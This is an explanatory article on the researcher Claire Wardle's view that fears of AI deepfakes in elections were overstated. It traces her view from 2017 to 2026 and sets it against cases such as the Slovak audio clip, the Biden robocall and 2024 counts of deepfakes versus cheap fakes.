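# Claire Wardle's caution about fears of AI deepfakes in elections

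## Wardle's work and early view of deepfakes, 2017 to 2022

Claire Wardle is a British researcher who studies misinformation and trains journalists to deal with it. After a doctorate in communication at the University of Pennsylvania, she taught BBC staff to verify material from social media and worked for the UN refugee agency. In 2015, according to Brown University's *Claire Wardle*, she co-founded First Draft, a nonprofit that monitored misleading content around elections and trained newsrooms to handle it. In 2017 she and the technology journalist Hossein Derakhshan wrote *Information Disorder*, a report for the Council of Europe whose terms policymakers and researchers widely adopted. She later co-founded the Information Futures Lab at Brown University's School of Public Health. She has been an associate professor at Cornell University since the summer of 2024, according to the Thouron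 Award's profile *Claire Wardle fighting misinformation*.

Wardle is also well known for her caution about fears of AI in elections. By 2023 generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a request) had become cheap and publicly available, and many people expected large numbers of deepfakes in the campaigns of that year and the next. A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Wardle thought older kinds of deception still worked perfectly well. She had held some version of that view since at least 2018, and it grew out of the way she classified misleading content.

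### The information disorder framework

The 2017 report began with Wardle's irritation at the phrase "fake news". She told PolCommTech in an interview that she refused to use it because much of the material was not fake, much of it was not news, and people were using the label to attack independent media.

Wardle and Derakhshan instead classified content by whether it is false and whether the person sharing it means harm. Misinformation is false or misleading content shared without intent to deceive, while disinformation is spread in order to deceive or cause harm. They coined "malinformation" for genuine material that people use to harm. Wardle's guide for First Draft, *Understanding Information disorder*, gives the example of the Russian hack and leak of emails from Hillary Clinton's campaign. The umbrella term for all three is "information disorder".

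The category depends on the sharer's intent, so the same picture can change category when someone else shares it. In the summer of 2018, a photograph of a child in a cage caused outrage and drew more than 20,000 retweets. It came from a protest that activists had staged at Dallas City Hall two days earlier. The person who posted it did not know that, so Wardle counted the post as misinformation. It would have been disinformation if a propagandist had posted the photograph knowing where it came from.

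Wardle had also published a list of seven types of content in February 2017, sorted by technique and ranging from satire to outright invention.

| Type | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Satire or parody | Jokes that readers take as fact, or lies that their makers label as jokes to escape fact-checkers | A 2019 parody of Joe Biden's campaign site that Google ranked above the real one |
| False connection | Headlines that the article does not bear out | Clickbait |
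| Misleading content | Partial quotes, selective statistics, cropped photographs | A newspaper chart of judicial appointments with symbols drawn out of scale |
| False context | Genuine material with a false account of what it shows | A 2015 photograph of Syrian refugees on Lesbos, shared in 2018 as a migrant "caravan" heading for the US |
| Imposter content | False material under a trusted name or logo | A notice with BBC branding that told British voters in 2017 to vote on different days according to party |
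| Manipulated content | Genuine material that someone has doctored | The slowed-down Nancy Pelosi video of 2019 |
| Fabricated content | Wholly invented material | Deepfakes |

The scheme is not fully consistent. A real photograph with a false caption counts as false context, which is on a list of types of mis- and disinformation, yet First Draft's guide also classes reframed genuine material as malinformation, which is supposed to be true. Wardle herself criticised the framework in 2023. For the argument about deepfakes, the important distinction is at the bottom of the table, where Wardle separated doctoring something real from making something up.

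### The Pelosi video

In May 2019 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, gave a speech. A few hours later a version appeared online in which she sounded drunk. Someone had slowed the recording so that she seemed to slur her words. This was a cheap fake: misleading media that people make without AI, for example by slowing, cutting or miscaptioning real footage. (Other writers call these cheapfakes or shallowfakes.)

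In *The Age of Information Disorder*, a 2020 handbook chapter for journalists, Wardle classed the Pelosi video as manipulated content and deepfakes as fabricated content. She thought the video's technique was powerful because the speech had really happened. Viewers who knew that Pelosi had given it in front of that backdrop had good reason to trust the clip, and only its speed was false. More generally, Wardle held that the most effective disinformation has a kernel of truth, and she reported that her organisation most often saw false context, which needs no editing.

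Platforms had also become tougher on invented stories and fake accounts, and First Draft found that propagandists had learned to reframe genuine content because automated systems were less likely to catch it. Some of this content was not eligible for fact-checking. In her 2019 Scientific American article, *Misinformation Has Created a New World Disorder*, Wardle pointed out that the Pelosi clip reached many more people once the mainstream media covered it, and that repetition makes a false impression stick even with viewers who have heard the correction.

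Wardle based this account on watching a great deal of misleading content. She did not test whether the slowed clip persuaded more people than a deepfake of Pelosi would have. The categories also overlap more than the table suggests, since many deepfakes start from footage of a real person. One that circulated of Kim Kardashian used AI to fit her mouth and expressions to a voice actor's words. If a familiar setting makes viewers trust a slowed video, it should also make them trust a lip-synced one. So the kernel of truth explains why cheap fakes work, but it doesn't give them a lasting advantage over good deepfakes.

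### "Forget deepfakes"

Wardle was paying attention to deepfakes in 2018. That June, First Draft partnered with WITNESS, a Brooklyn human-rights group that was looking into how deepfakes would affect video evidence, as Knowable Magazine reported. In December she contributed *Forget deepfakes misinformation is showing up in our most personal online spaces* (2018) to Nieman Lab's annual predictions about journalism. The piece drew on six months of monitoring before the Brazilian presidential election and the US midterms.

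First Draft had mostly found recycled photographs there, along with images out of context and statistics that were easy to misread. People shared this material as standalone pictures on Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and WhatsApp, and it mostly concerned election integrity, immigration, hatred of particular groups and conspiracy theories about global power. Wardle said deepfakes were "roughly four years away" from being good enough to do real harm. She attributed this judgement to academics and technologists, without naming any, and acknowledged that she might be naive.

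Wardle's worry was the slow, steady flow of divisive memes in closed or short-lived spaces such as WhatsApp groups and Instagram Stories, where messages come from friends and family and outsiders cannot see them. Much of this material was lawful opinion that nobody could formally fact-check. She conceded that the memes might have no outsized effect and that no long-term studies existed, but she did not think there was time to wait ten years for such studies.

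That short piece contains two arguments. The first is that deepfakes were not yet good enough, which by her estimate would stop being true around the end of 2022. The second is that divisive material does not need to be sophisticated, which could remain true however good the software became.

### Warnings about context and about doubt, 2019 and 2020

In August 2019 Wardle made a video for The New York Times in which the newspaper used deepfake software to turn her into the singer Adele. In Nieman Lab's *What should newsrooms do about deepfakes?* (2019), John Bowers, Tim Hwang and Jonathan Zittrain wrote that Wardle had argued the likely impact of deepfakes was overhyped, and they agreed. They argued that propagandists are pragmatic and that people who want to believe a conspiracy theory will do so on thin evidence, so more convincing fakes may not win many more converts. But they thought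 deepfakes could still hurt newsrooms by making verification slow and expensive in the first hours after a clip appears, while less careful outlets rushed to report it.

In the Scientific American article, published the next month, Wardle's central claim was that propagandists were weaponising context rather than content. She later revised the online text, which covers her monitoring of eight elections between 2016 and 2020. Much of the article explains why crude material works. A meme often leaves out its premise or conclusion, and viewers who supply the missing part feel they belong to the group that gets the reference. In her most striking example, which involved no faked footage, Russian operatives set up two Facebook pages in 2016, one for Texan secessionists and one for American Muslims. They used the pages to advertise rival protests at the same time and place in Houston, where two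 crowds of real people turned up to oppose each other.

A narrative is the broader story that many separate posts support, and Wardle named repetition and familiarity as two of the most effective ways to fix a misleading one in people's minds. If she is right, even a perfect fake video repeats the narrative only once, and many posts that are easier to make can supply the other repetitions. She ended by advising people to accept their vulnerability calmly, because fearmongering would feed conspiracy theories and reduce trust in good sources and democratic institutions. She offered no evidence for this at the time, but it was an early form of a worry that became central to her later caution.

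A related worry was that people would doubt genuine footage, and this had already happened in Gabon. Many people there thought President Ali Bongo looked wrong in an official video and suspected a deepfake. A week later, in January 2019, soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video among their reasons. MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn't the deepfakes themselves* reported that forensic analysts never found any sign of alteration, and that the security company Deeptrace had found no known deepfakes in disinformation campaigns.

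The doubters in Gabon may have been sincere, but a politician can also deliberately exploit the same uncertainty. The benefit a person gets by falsely dismissing genuine evidence as fake is called the liar's dividend. NATO StratCom COE's *Deepfakes primer and forecast* listed it among the technology's possible harms, and researchers have since run experiments on how well such denials work.

Wardle put this danger ahead of deepfakes themselves when she chaired a panel at the 2020 International Symposium on Online Journalism. ISOJ's transcript, *How to fight deepfake and cheapfake videos* (2020), records her telling the audience, "I'm not losing sleep over the threat of deepfakes right now," and adding that she worried more about people denying real events by calling them deepfakes. She then said that the threat was real and that "we could actually be in really serious trouble by 2022", the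 same date her 2018 forecast implied. She also admitted that she found the panic useful, because newsrooms that had ignored manipulated images for a decade now invited her to talk about deepfakes, and she could tell them to worry about cheap fakes.

Her fellow panellists supported her view from their daily work. Rhona Tarrant of Storyful, a company that verifies social media footage for newsrooms, said most of the deepfakes she saw came from people warning about deepfakes, and that her biggest problem was video taken out of context. Christina Anagnostopoulos, who led fact-checking at Reuters, said her teams had seen every kind of video manipulation except deepfakes, "that we know of". That qualification matters a little, because Matthew Wright of the Rochester Institute of Technology had just explained that no team in Facebook's detection contest had exceeded 70% accuracy on unseen videos.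 Still, a national politician shown in a convincing fake would deny it within hours, whether or not software detected it, so it is unlikely that the teams missed many.

Wardle still worried about where the technology was going. Scholastic's *When You Can't Trust Your Eyes*, a November 2020 article for school pupils, quoted her as calling deepfakes "eerily dystopian" and predicting that they would only get more realistic and cheaper to make. The article also repeats the plea that closes her 2019 video, not to share anything you aren't completely sure of, so the remark may be older than the article. According to the article, she also said that the sophistication of the technology matters less than how a fake taps into anger or fear that people already feel.

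### Deepfakes in the 2020 US election

Politicians and academics had spent two years predicting that deepfakes would damage the 2020 presidential election. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (Meneses, 2021) lists many of these warnings. Senator Marco Rubio compared a realistic fake video to aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons as a means of threatening the United States. A year before the election, the security firm Nisos was nearly alone in forecasting that disinformation campaigns would not use deepfakes widely.

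Nisos was right. NPR's *Where Are The Deepfakes In This Presidential Election?* found few examples a month before the vote. The notable exception was a clip of Joe Biden sticking out his tongue, which President Trump retweeted and most viewers could easily tell was doctored. Ordinary editing was common. Tim Hwang and Clint Watts described two examples from a single day in August in The Washington Post's *Deepfakes are coming for American democracy. Here's how we can prepare*. A senior House Republican shared a video cut to distort Biden's views on police funding, and the White House social media director shared one that made Biden appear to fall asleep in an interview. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Meme Warfare* (2021) added a viral claim that Biden had worn a wire to a debate, when the supposed wire was a crease in his shirt.

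RAND's *Deepfakes Aren't the Disinformation Threat They're Made Out to Be* (2023) described the election as full of fakery but "ultimately uninfluenced by deepfakes". Such judgements rest on how few cases came to light rather than on any measurement of votes, though with so few cases there was little to measure.

AI did help with one deception that drew real attention. A 64-page dossier on the supposed Chinese business links of Biden's son Hunter was attributed to Martin Aspen, an invented author with an AI-generated photograph. Such a picture is not usually called a deepfake, because it doesn't show a real person appearing to say or do something. Wardle had flagged this use of AI at the symposium, after a similar fake student surfaced in Britain. She said there was clearly already an issue with head-on profile pictures.

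NPR's sources gave two explanations for why there were so few deepfakes in the 2020 election. Hany Farid, a specialist in visual misinformation at Berkeley, compared a deepfake to a bazooka and a spliced video to a slingshot, and said that the slingshot works. Sources also said that deepfakes were still expensive and difficult to make, though Matt Turek of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, expected that to change within a few years. These explanations match Wardle's two arguments from 2018, and the 2020 election is consistent with both. Cheap tools would lead to more deepfakes if difficulty had held forgers back, but might change little if forgers didn't need deepfakes.

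Meneses had a different explanation. He agreed that the warnings looked exaggerated in hindsight, but argued that the exaggeration had helped prevent the harm. He said it had led Facebook and Twitter to adopt rules against manipulated media in early 2020, led California to ban deceptive videos of candidates within 60 days of an election, and made the public warier. He also thought it very likely that platforms had blocked some deepfakes before anyone saw them.

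That last suggestion looks weak given the evidence in Meneses's own paper. The winning program in Facebook's detection contest missed more than a third of the deepfakes it was shown, and Twitter did not mention deepfakes when it reported labelling 300,000 misleading election tweets. Deterrence is harder to rule out, because a forger who decided against using a deepfake would leave no evidence. Meneses finished the paper within three months of the vote and called its formula a product of American circumstances, above all the memory of 2016. He warned that countries that had not had that scare could not count on the same result.

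## What Wardle said about AI and elections in 2023 and 2024

Wardle's 2018 estimate implied that deepfakes would be good enough to do real harm by about the end of 2022. By late 2023 many people thought they were. On 28 December 2023 Fortune carried an Associated Press story in which Oren Etzioni, an AI expert and emeritus professor at the University of Washington, said "I expect a tsunami of misinformation." He added that he couldn't prove it and hoped to be wrong, but was "completely terrified". He imagined people being fooled days before the vote by realistic footage of President Biden being rushed to hospital, or of bombings that never happened.

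Much of the story was about older problems. False claims about the 2020 election were still circulating, and the advocacy group Free Press had found that X, Meta and YouTube had dropped a total of 17 policies against hate and misinformation. Roberta Braga of the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas expected old narratives to be recycled with more sophisticated tactics, which is close to what Wardle would have predicted.

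In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk, a ranking that the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* quotes. According to the Munich Security Conference, the Forum also ranked AI-generated misinformation and disinformation second among the risks most likely to cause a global crisis that year. The conference's polling in the G7 countries, Brazil, China, India and South Africa showed a steep rise in public worry about AI and about enemy disinformation campaigns.

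Wardle made few known comments on AI and elections in these two years, and the fullest come from one television interview. Much of the thinking behind her comments is in an essay that doesn't mention deepfakes.

### The 2023 essay

In *Misunderstanding Misinformation*, published in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology in spring 2023, Wardle called misinformation, disinformation and malinformation, terms she had done much to popularise, an "overly simple, tidy framework I no longer find useful". She complained that researchers spent their time deciding whether each post was accurate and whether its author meant to mislead, and so missed the pattern that the posts formed together.

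To show what the terms "misinformation" and "disinformation" leave out, Wardle described "Lynda", a fictional woman based on many real people she tracked online. Lynda believes vaccines are dangerous. She searches databases for new research, watches regulatory hearings and reads the leaflets that come with vaccines. She shares what she finds without the context, such as a scientist's admission that more research is needed. "Misinformation" fits her badly because she isn't carelessly sharing things she failed to check. "Disinformation" doesn't fit either, because she sincerely wants to warn people about a health system that she believes has hurt her or someone she loves. Many of her individual posts are accurate, but they support a false story, for instance that governments are using vaccines to control the population.

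Lynda probably also posts in groups claiming that the 2020 election was stolen, and shares memes denying climate change. Wardle suspected that people like her produce a disproportionate share of problematic content, but researchers funded to study a single topic rarely track the same person across subjects. She had the same objection to studying elections in isolation. She argued that funders fixate on scheduled events, while manipulators will exploit any outrage, whether over a royal documentary, a celebrity divorce or the World Cup.

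She was still making this argument in April 2024, when she moderated a panel at Brown. *Experts discuss misinformation, artificial intelligence, grassroots solutions at panel* (2024), in The Brown Daily Herald, reports that she described vaccine scepticism as a slippery slope towards climate denial and warned against thinking in silos. The article's remarks on AI came from other speakers, mainly Abbie Richards of the watchdog Media Matters, who said people often design AI-generated content to earn money from the platforms.

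In the essay, Wardle mainly argued that narratives influence people more than any single post does. She compared posts to water dripping on stone. One drop does no harm, but over months the drops cut deep grooves. She thought the effect was especially strong when a narrative matched what people already believed. Her main evidence was her team's November 2020 study of 20 million social media posts about COVID-19 vaccines. The most frequent narrative on all three platforms studied was about liberty and freedom. People more often discussed whether they would be forced to get vaccinated or carry proof of vaccination than whether the vaccines were safe. Yet agencies such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were equipped to talk only about safety, efficacy and necessity.

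That is good evidence that someone checking posts for false statements about safety would have missed the main conversation. It is weaker evidence that repetition gradually changes people's minds, because the team studied what people said, and how often a narrative appears doesn't show whether it persuaded anyone.

Like her 2019 point about repetition, the claim implies that a single deepfake released just before a vote is less likely to decide it, though Wardle did not draw that inference in the essay. But a fake that gives the wrong polling date can do harm without changing anyone's worldview, because people only have to believe it for a day. And if harm comes from many small repetitions, software that makes posts nearly free to produce could be a serious problem even if none of the posts is impressive. The essay mentions ChatGPT only in passing, as an example of how quickly the technology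 changes.

### The PBS interview

In late 2023 Wardle taught a class on electoral disinformation for the International Center for Journalists, ahead of elections in the US, Mexico and India. She warned, "What I'm telling you today might look very different in three months' time" (Martinez, 2023, *Tips for Addressing Electoral Disinformation*). This was sensible, as by the end of February 2024 someone had used a fake Biden voice to phone voters in New Hampshire, and OpenAI had unveiled Sora, which generates video from a written description.

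Hari Sreenivasan interviewed Wardle on 14 March 2024 for PBS's *How AI-Generated Content Is Impacting Elections*, alongside Sam Gregory, the executive director of WITNESS, which had worked with First Draft on deepfakes in 2018. Wardle began by saying that people are used to lies, but not to the amount of content they now see or how fast it spreads.

Sreenivasan then showed two AI-generated images of Donald Trump with groups of Black people, one apparently set at a Christmas party. People with no connection to the Trump campaign had made them, and a careful viewer could spot misspelled words on a hat. Sreenivasan asked what the danger was, since Trump does have Black supporters.

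Wardle first answered that someone could have made the same kind of content with more basic editing. But she also said that if people don't care that a picture is false because it might have been true, they lose the foundation for their decisions. She wanted clear labels on both AI-generated and photoshopped pictures to keep the historical record accurate.

She was right about basic editing. A competent Photoshop user could have put Trump at that party years earlier, but it would have taken skill and some time. An image generator lets almost anyone make dozens of such pictures in an afternoon, and Wardle had just named the amount of content as one of the things that had changed. Her answer is a good reason to think that AI had not made a new kind of lie possible here, but it gives little indication of how many more lies of the old kind people would now tell.

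Wardle's next point was about attention. Many people who spread disinformation have tiny audiences, she said, and what they are desperate for is "the megaphone that the media brings". Their methods are mostly not clever uses of technology. They try to provoke outrage and get journalists to cover it, as happened with the Pelosi video. She concluded that the attention economy, in which companies compete for people's time and make money from it, "is a bigger problem, I think, than the technology itself". (PBS faced the same difficulty in showing the Trump images to a national audience, and used graphics to identify them as fake and discourage anyone from reusing them.)

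This is the closest Wardle came in the interview to saying that people worried too much about AI. She was ranking two problems, and the smaller one could still be large. The word "overhyped" comes from the 2019 Nieman Lab article's paraphrase of her, and she never used it herself to describe deepfakes. Simon and Altay were blunter in 2024, writing in *Generative AI and elections* that concerns were "overblown in light of the available evidence".

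### Cloned voices and Sora

Three of Wardle's five answers in the interview were mainly about her worries, the first of which was audio. Asked about the Biden robocall, she said that people are bad at spotting fakes by eye and worse by ear, and that scammers in other countries were already imitating the voices of relatives in trouble. An Associated Press story published in Fortune (2024) the same day similarly noted that audio lacks the visual signs that can give away a doctored picture. It quoted deepfake specialist Henry Ajder as saying that people are more used to judging with their eyes.

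Wardle was especially concerned that AI could be used to impersonate trusted local people during elections. She imagined a call in the cloned voice of a faith leader saying he wouldn't bother voting, or that voting might be dangerous. She called this a potential threat and gave no example of it happening. She advised double-checking such a message before trusting it, and said she didn't want to make people "overly concerned".

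The scenario fits Wardle's 2018 worry about messages from friends and family, but it doesn't fit well with her argument about the media's megaphone. A fake pastor phoning his congregation would do better without press coverage. Unlike a national politician, a pastor might not hear about the fake in time to deny it before the polls closed. Gregory also pointed out that people can run a reverse image search on a suspicious picture but have no equivalent for sound.

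Her second worry was fakes that appeal to nostalgia. Sreenivasan played an AI clip imitating the voice of Paul Harvey, a much-loved American broadcaster who died in 2009. It reworked Harvey's speech about God making farmers so that God makes Trump. Wardle said that overwhelmed people rely on mental shortcuts, such as a voice they used to trust. She saw a pattern of fakes drawing on people's feelings about earlier, less charged political times, and called it "exceptionally powerful". Gregory had just described an Indonesian party that used a deepfake of the dead dictator Suharto to ask for votes.

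Wardle referred to psychological studies without naming any. Familiar things feel more believable, but that doesn't show that the Harvey clip won Trump any votes. The effect she described doesn't require deception, though. A listener who knows that Harvey is dead may still warm to the voice, so counting the people a fake fooled would leave out part of what concerned her.

She was most critical of Sora. She said her first reaction to the videos was awe and her second was "how is this allowed?" She compared it to putting a car on the interstate that goes twice as fast as the others, with no seatbelts and no rules of the road. She thought a watermark that someone could edit out would not be enough, and wanted companies to embed more sophisticated markings before releasing such products. She noted that the US had a regulatory framework for new foods and cars but not for these tools. With the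 election months away, she was concerned that companies were releasing them faster than the public could adapt.

She overstated how widely available Sora was. OpenAI had published sample videos in February and given access to safety testers and some artists, but the public could not use it until December 2024, after the US election. Her broader complaint still applied to image generators and voice-cloning software, which people were already using to make political fakes.

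The interview ended with a warning about panic from Gregory, not Wardle. After Wardle's remarks on Sora, he said, without being asked a question, that he feared people were panicking, that the panic was driving hasty actions and "a real degradation of trust", and that it helped malicious users. He credited Wardle with the call to prepare more actively. Gregory had also answered the question about the liar's dividend, which came up because Trump had dismissed an unflattering advertisement by the Lincoln Project, a group that opposes him, as the work of AI. Wardle had made related points in 2019 and 2020, so she may well have agreed with him, but she didn't say so in the interview.

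### Zommer's paraphrase and Wardle's later comments

The 2024 statement that best matches Wardle's reputation is second-hand. It comes from Laura Zommer, a co-founder of Factchequeado, a fact-checking organisation that tracks Spanish-language disinformation in the US. A week before the US election, in *Electoral Disinformation, But No AI Revolution Ahead of the US Election — Yet*, Zommer (2024) reviewed what the organisation had seen. She wrote that perhaps deepfakes had not been necessary in this election because cheap fakes were still reaching people effectively, as Wardle "often assesses".

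The article doesn't quote Wardle or say where she made this assessment. "Often" suggests a general view that Zommer had heard several times, and "perhaps" suggests that Zommer was applying it to the 2024 election herself. Zommer also used "cheap fakes" broadly enough to include emotional and misleading headlines, which makes it easier to conclude that they had most of the effect. Content can also reach people without persuading them.

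Zommer's own observations give the paraphrase some support. Her team had found fewer deepfake videos and manipulated audio clips of the presidential candidates than it had feared. The leading false narrative was that ineligible people, especially undocumented immigrants, were voting or would vote. It appeared in hundreds of pieces of content, some of which people had paid to promote, and was one of ten types of electoral disinformation that Latin American fact-checkers had listed in 2018. Wardle's essay would lead one to expect an old story like this to recur in many forms. But Zommer also said AI had increased the amount of false political content, and her team found AI images of Kamala Harris in a communist leader's outfit and of Secret Service agents smiling after the first attempt to assassinate Trump. She was still worried about fake audio on WhatsApp.

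The claim that deepfakes were unnecessary in 2024 comes from Zommer's paraphrase, and the word "overhyped" comes from an older paraphrase. Wardle's own remarks from these two years are about basic editing, the media's megaphone and the attention economy, and she expressed at least as many worries alongside them.

Wardle does not appear to have published a retrospective on deepfakes in the 2024 elections. Some of her later research on AI concerned health. For example, in *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, Wardle, Urbani and Wang interviewed people and had them think aloud as they looked for health information with Google's AI summaries, ChatGPT and Alexa.

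Wardle returned to the broader subject of AI and misinformation in March 2026, in the Cornell Chronicle's *Research Matters*. She recalled that when she started working with the BBC in about 2007, it dealt with perhaps three hoaxes a year. Now, she said, it was hoaxed "three times a second", and AI had put the problem "on steroids". The figure is obviously an exaggeration, but her tone is more alarmed than in most of the PBS interview. She still thought that relatively few people deliberately create false information to cause harm, and said there would be no problem if ordinary users didn't constantly click the share button.

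## Deepfakes and older tactics in elections, 2023 to 2026

### The recording in Slovakia

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, an audio clip appeared online in which Michal Šimečka, the main pro-European candidate, seemed to discuss electoral fraud with a prominent journalist. Both quickly said it was fake. It still went viral, helped by a Slovak rule that bars the media from discussing election news just before a vote. Šimečka then lost to Robert Fico, who had promised to end military support for Ukraine. The Times of London asked whether this was the first election swung by deepfakes, and other commentators treated it as a preview of elections in 2024.

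The argument that the clip swung the result rests mostly on polls, since Šimečka lost despite an apparent lead in the exit polls. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, reply that Fico's distrustful supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters, so the polls probably understated his support. Exit pollsters also question people who have already voted, so their figures should already include anyone the clip had won over to Fico. The gap between the exit polls and the result is therefore a sign of bad polling, unless those voters were also unusually reluctant to answer questions.

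De Nadal and Jančárik think Fico's victory had older causes. Pro-Kremlin websites had been active in Slovakia since at least 2010, shifting with the news from Crimea to COVID-19 to the war in Ukraine. Almost four in five Slovaks saw Russia as their traditional Slavic brother. Only 18% trusted their government before the election, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation.

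These facts explain how a pro-Russian candidate could win without a deepfake. They don't show that the deepfake had no effect, and they may have made it more effective, since people who already think elections are rigged will readily believe a recording of a politician rigging one. De Nadal and Jančárik accept this, and add that the clip seems to have spread widely on pro-Fico Telegram channels and that prominent politicians shared it, though Fico did not. The claim that it swung the election is therefore unsupported, but it could have moved some votes. The case fits Wardle's thinking only in part, because the clip drew on a years-old narrative, as she would expect, but was a single well-timed fake rather than many posts over months.

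### The Biden robocall

In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received an automated phone call in which a voice like Joe Biden's told them not to vote in it. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, a researcher on free speech, says up to 20,000 people received the call. Tuquero (2024), in *'Not the AI election'*, a review of the campaign for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that a New Orleans street magician made the voice and said it had taken him 20 minutes and cost $1.

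Within weeks, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) banned AI-generated voices in robocalls. It later imposed a $6 million fine on the political consultant who had hired the magician. State prosecutors also brought 13 felony charges against the consultant, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

Nobody has shown that the call kept many people at home, and Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Princeton computer scientists writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, pointed out that it could only work on someone who believed the president was personally phoning to ask them not to vote. They added that a human impersonator could have made the call about as easily, because it was a fixed recording.

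Tuquero noted that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. Other campaigns may have seen no use for such calls, or a $6 million fine may have deterred them. The same uncertainty applies to Meneses's argument about 2020.

### Counting deepfakes and cheap fakes in 2024

Kapoor and Narayanan's main contribution was to examine many cases together, using all 78 entries in a WIRED database of known uses of AI for political content in elections around the world in 2024. They judged whether the person behind each one meant to deceive, and estimated what the deceptive items would have cost to make without AI.

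Half of the 78 entries involved no intent to deceive. Some were satire, and others were chatbots giving voters wrong answers rather than deepfakes. Candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, in 19 of them apparently just to improve their materials. One Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Of the 39 deceptive entries, four were financial scams that used politicians' faces, leaving 35 known attempts at political deception in a year when nearly half the world's population could vote.

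Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that hiring a video editor, a Photoshop expert or an actor to produce each deceptive item would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. In one case someone had done this, and WIRED had mistakenly listed the video as AI. Donald Trump shared AI images of women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts to suggest that Taylor Swift's fans supported him. His campaign could have got similar pictures by handing out T-shirts at a rally, and two of the images he shared were real photographs of a supporter.

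Like Wardle's point about basic editing, this leaves open whether AI made such lies more common. A presidential campaign can easily afford a few hundred dollars, but a bored supporter would care whether a fake cost that much or $1. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that making fakes was never the hard part. AI lowers the cost of creating a false picture but not the cost of getting people to look at it.

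They also report the count that most directly supports Wardle's view of older tactics. The News Literacy Project, an American nonprofit, found that known misinformation about the 2024 US election used cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content. One Indian fact-checker reviewed about ten times as many cheap fakes and conventionally edited items as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to one. Meta said that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated, though the company has an obvious interest in a low figure.

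These counts may miss more AI content than cheap fakes, because fact-checkers can often expose a miscaptioned photograph by finding the original, while a wholly invented picture has no original. That bias would have to be very large to reverse a ratio of seven to one. The more serious limitation is that each item counts equally, whether it reaches ten people or ten million.

The biggest false stories of the US campaign, like the counts, suggest that AI played a limited role. Trump and his running mate, JD Vance, claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets, and AI images on that theme flooded the internet only afterwards. Trump also used speeches and interviews to spread the story about illegal voting that Zommer's team had seen most often. Intelligence agencies found that foreign operations used staged videos with actors more often than AI. In one such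 video, which analysts tied to a Russian network they call Storm-1516, a woman falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run crash. Paul Barrett of New York University told Tuquero that generative AI "turned out not to be necessary to mislead voters". Zommer had written almost the same thing before the vote.

Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University who helped build a database of political deepfakes, gave precautions some of the credit. Meta and OpenAI said their tools had rejected hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates, and sixteen states had passed laws on AI in elections. The rejected requests are better evidence than Meneses had for 2020, because they show people tried to make such images and failed. But many of those people may have wanted only a joke picture, and satire was the most common purpose of the deepfakes in Schiff's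 database.

### Why Simon and Altay expect small effects

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) give reasons to doubt that a few deepfakes could have had a large effect. Most of these reasons come from research that is older than generative AI.

Simon and Altay argue that AI can do harm by producing more misinformation only if people use it to make more false content than reliable content, voters see the false content, and it then persuades them. They grant the first condition for the sake of argument but think the second mostly isn't met. Voters are already overwhelmed with messages during a campaign, and most rely on a few sources they trust. Exposure to misinformation is concentrated among a small group who go looking for it, and they could already find more than they wanted online.

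Simon and Altay also doubt that higher-quality fakes would be more persuasive. People accept a false story because it suits their views or comes from someone they trust, and a picture taken out of context is enough for that. They argue that a poor smartphone video shared by the BBC would have far more impact than a much sharper one shared by an ordinary user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it.

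On persuasion, they rely on large experiments with political campaigning. Kalla and Broockman estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on candidate choice across 40 field experiments in US general elections, and found the same average in nine more experiments that they ran. Another team showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and found only small differences in turnout. A third team removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and detected no effect on turnout or on how favourably people saw the candidates. If campaigns with huge budgets can barely persuade voters, it would be surprising if an anonymous fake video persuaded many.

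This research supports Wardle on deepfakes but casts doubt on her claim that repeated posts gradually change people's minds. Simon and Altay accept that repetition makes claims more believable in psychology experiments, but doubt that the effect carries over well to politics. When researchers repeated false statements by Trump to participants, belief rose among Republicans and fell among Democrats. In other experiments, the effect disappeared when people distrusted the source. These findings partly agree with Wardle, who thought narratives worked best on people already inclined to believe them. But if mass persuasion nearly always fails, that applies to memes and miscaptioned photographs too, so it is inconsistent to use this research to dismiss deepfakes while claiming that those simpler tactics were swinging elections.

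The comparison with advertising is limited, though, because viewers know that an ad is trying to win them over, whereas a fake recording looks like evidence. Simon and Altay accept that people quickly update their beliefs when sources they trust report a fact, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II. They say AI can do little to make a source seem more trustworthy, but a cloned voice can imitate someone people already trust. Kalla and Broockman's estimate also covers general elections, where most voters can choose by party. The fake Biden call went out before a primary, where party loyalty doesn't help voters choose between candidates.

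### Private messages and uncounted votes

Databases of deepfakes mostly contain cases that became public. De Nadal and Jančárik object that propagandists increasingly use WhatsApp and Telegram, the kind of closed spaces that had worried Wardle and Zommer. De Nadal and Jančárik also doubt that findings of low exposure to misinformation apply everywhere, because the studies often cover a limited range of countries, and Slovaks trust the news much less than most people do.

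Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that WIRED's database may have gaps. They note that a separate list by the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, had only 133 entries even though it began earlier, in September 2023. The similarity between the lists is mildly reassuring about public cases, but both could have missed the same private ones. These possible gaps are a good reason to distrust the totals, but they don't show that deepfakes were the larger share of what went unseen, because cheap fakes also circulate out of view in WhatsApp groups.

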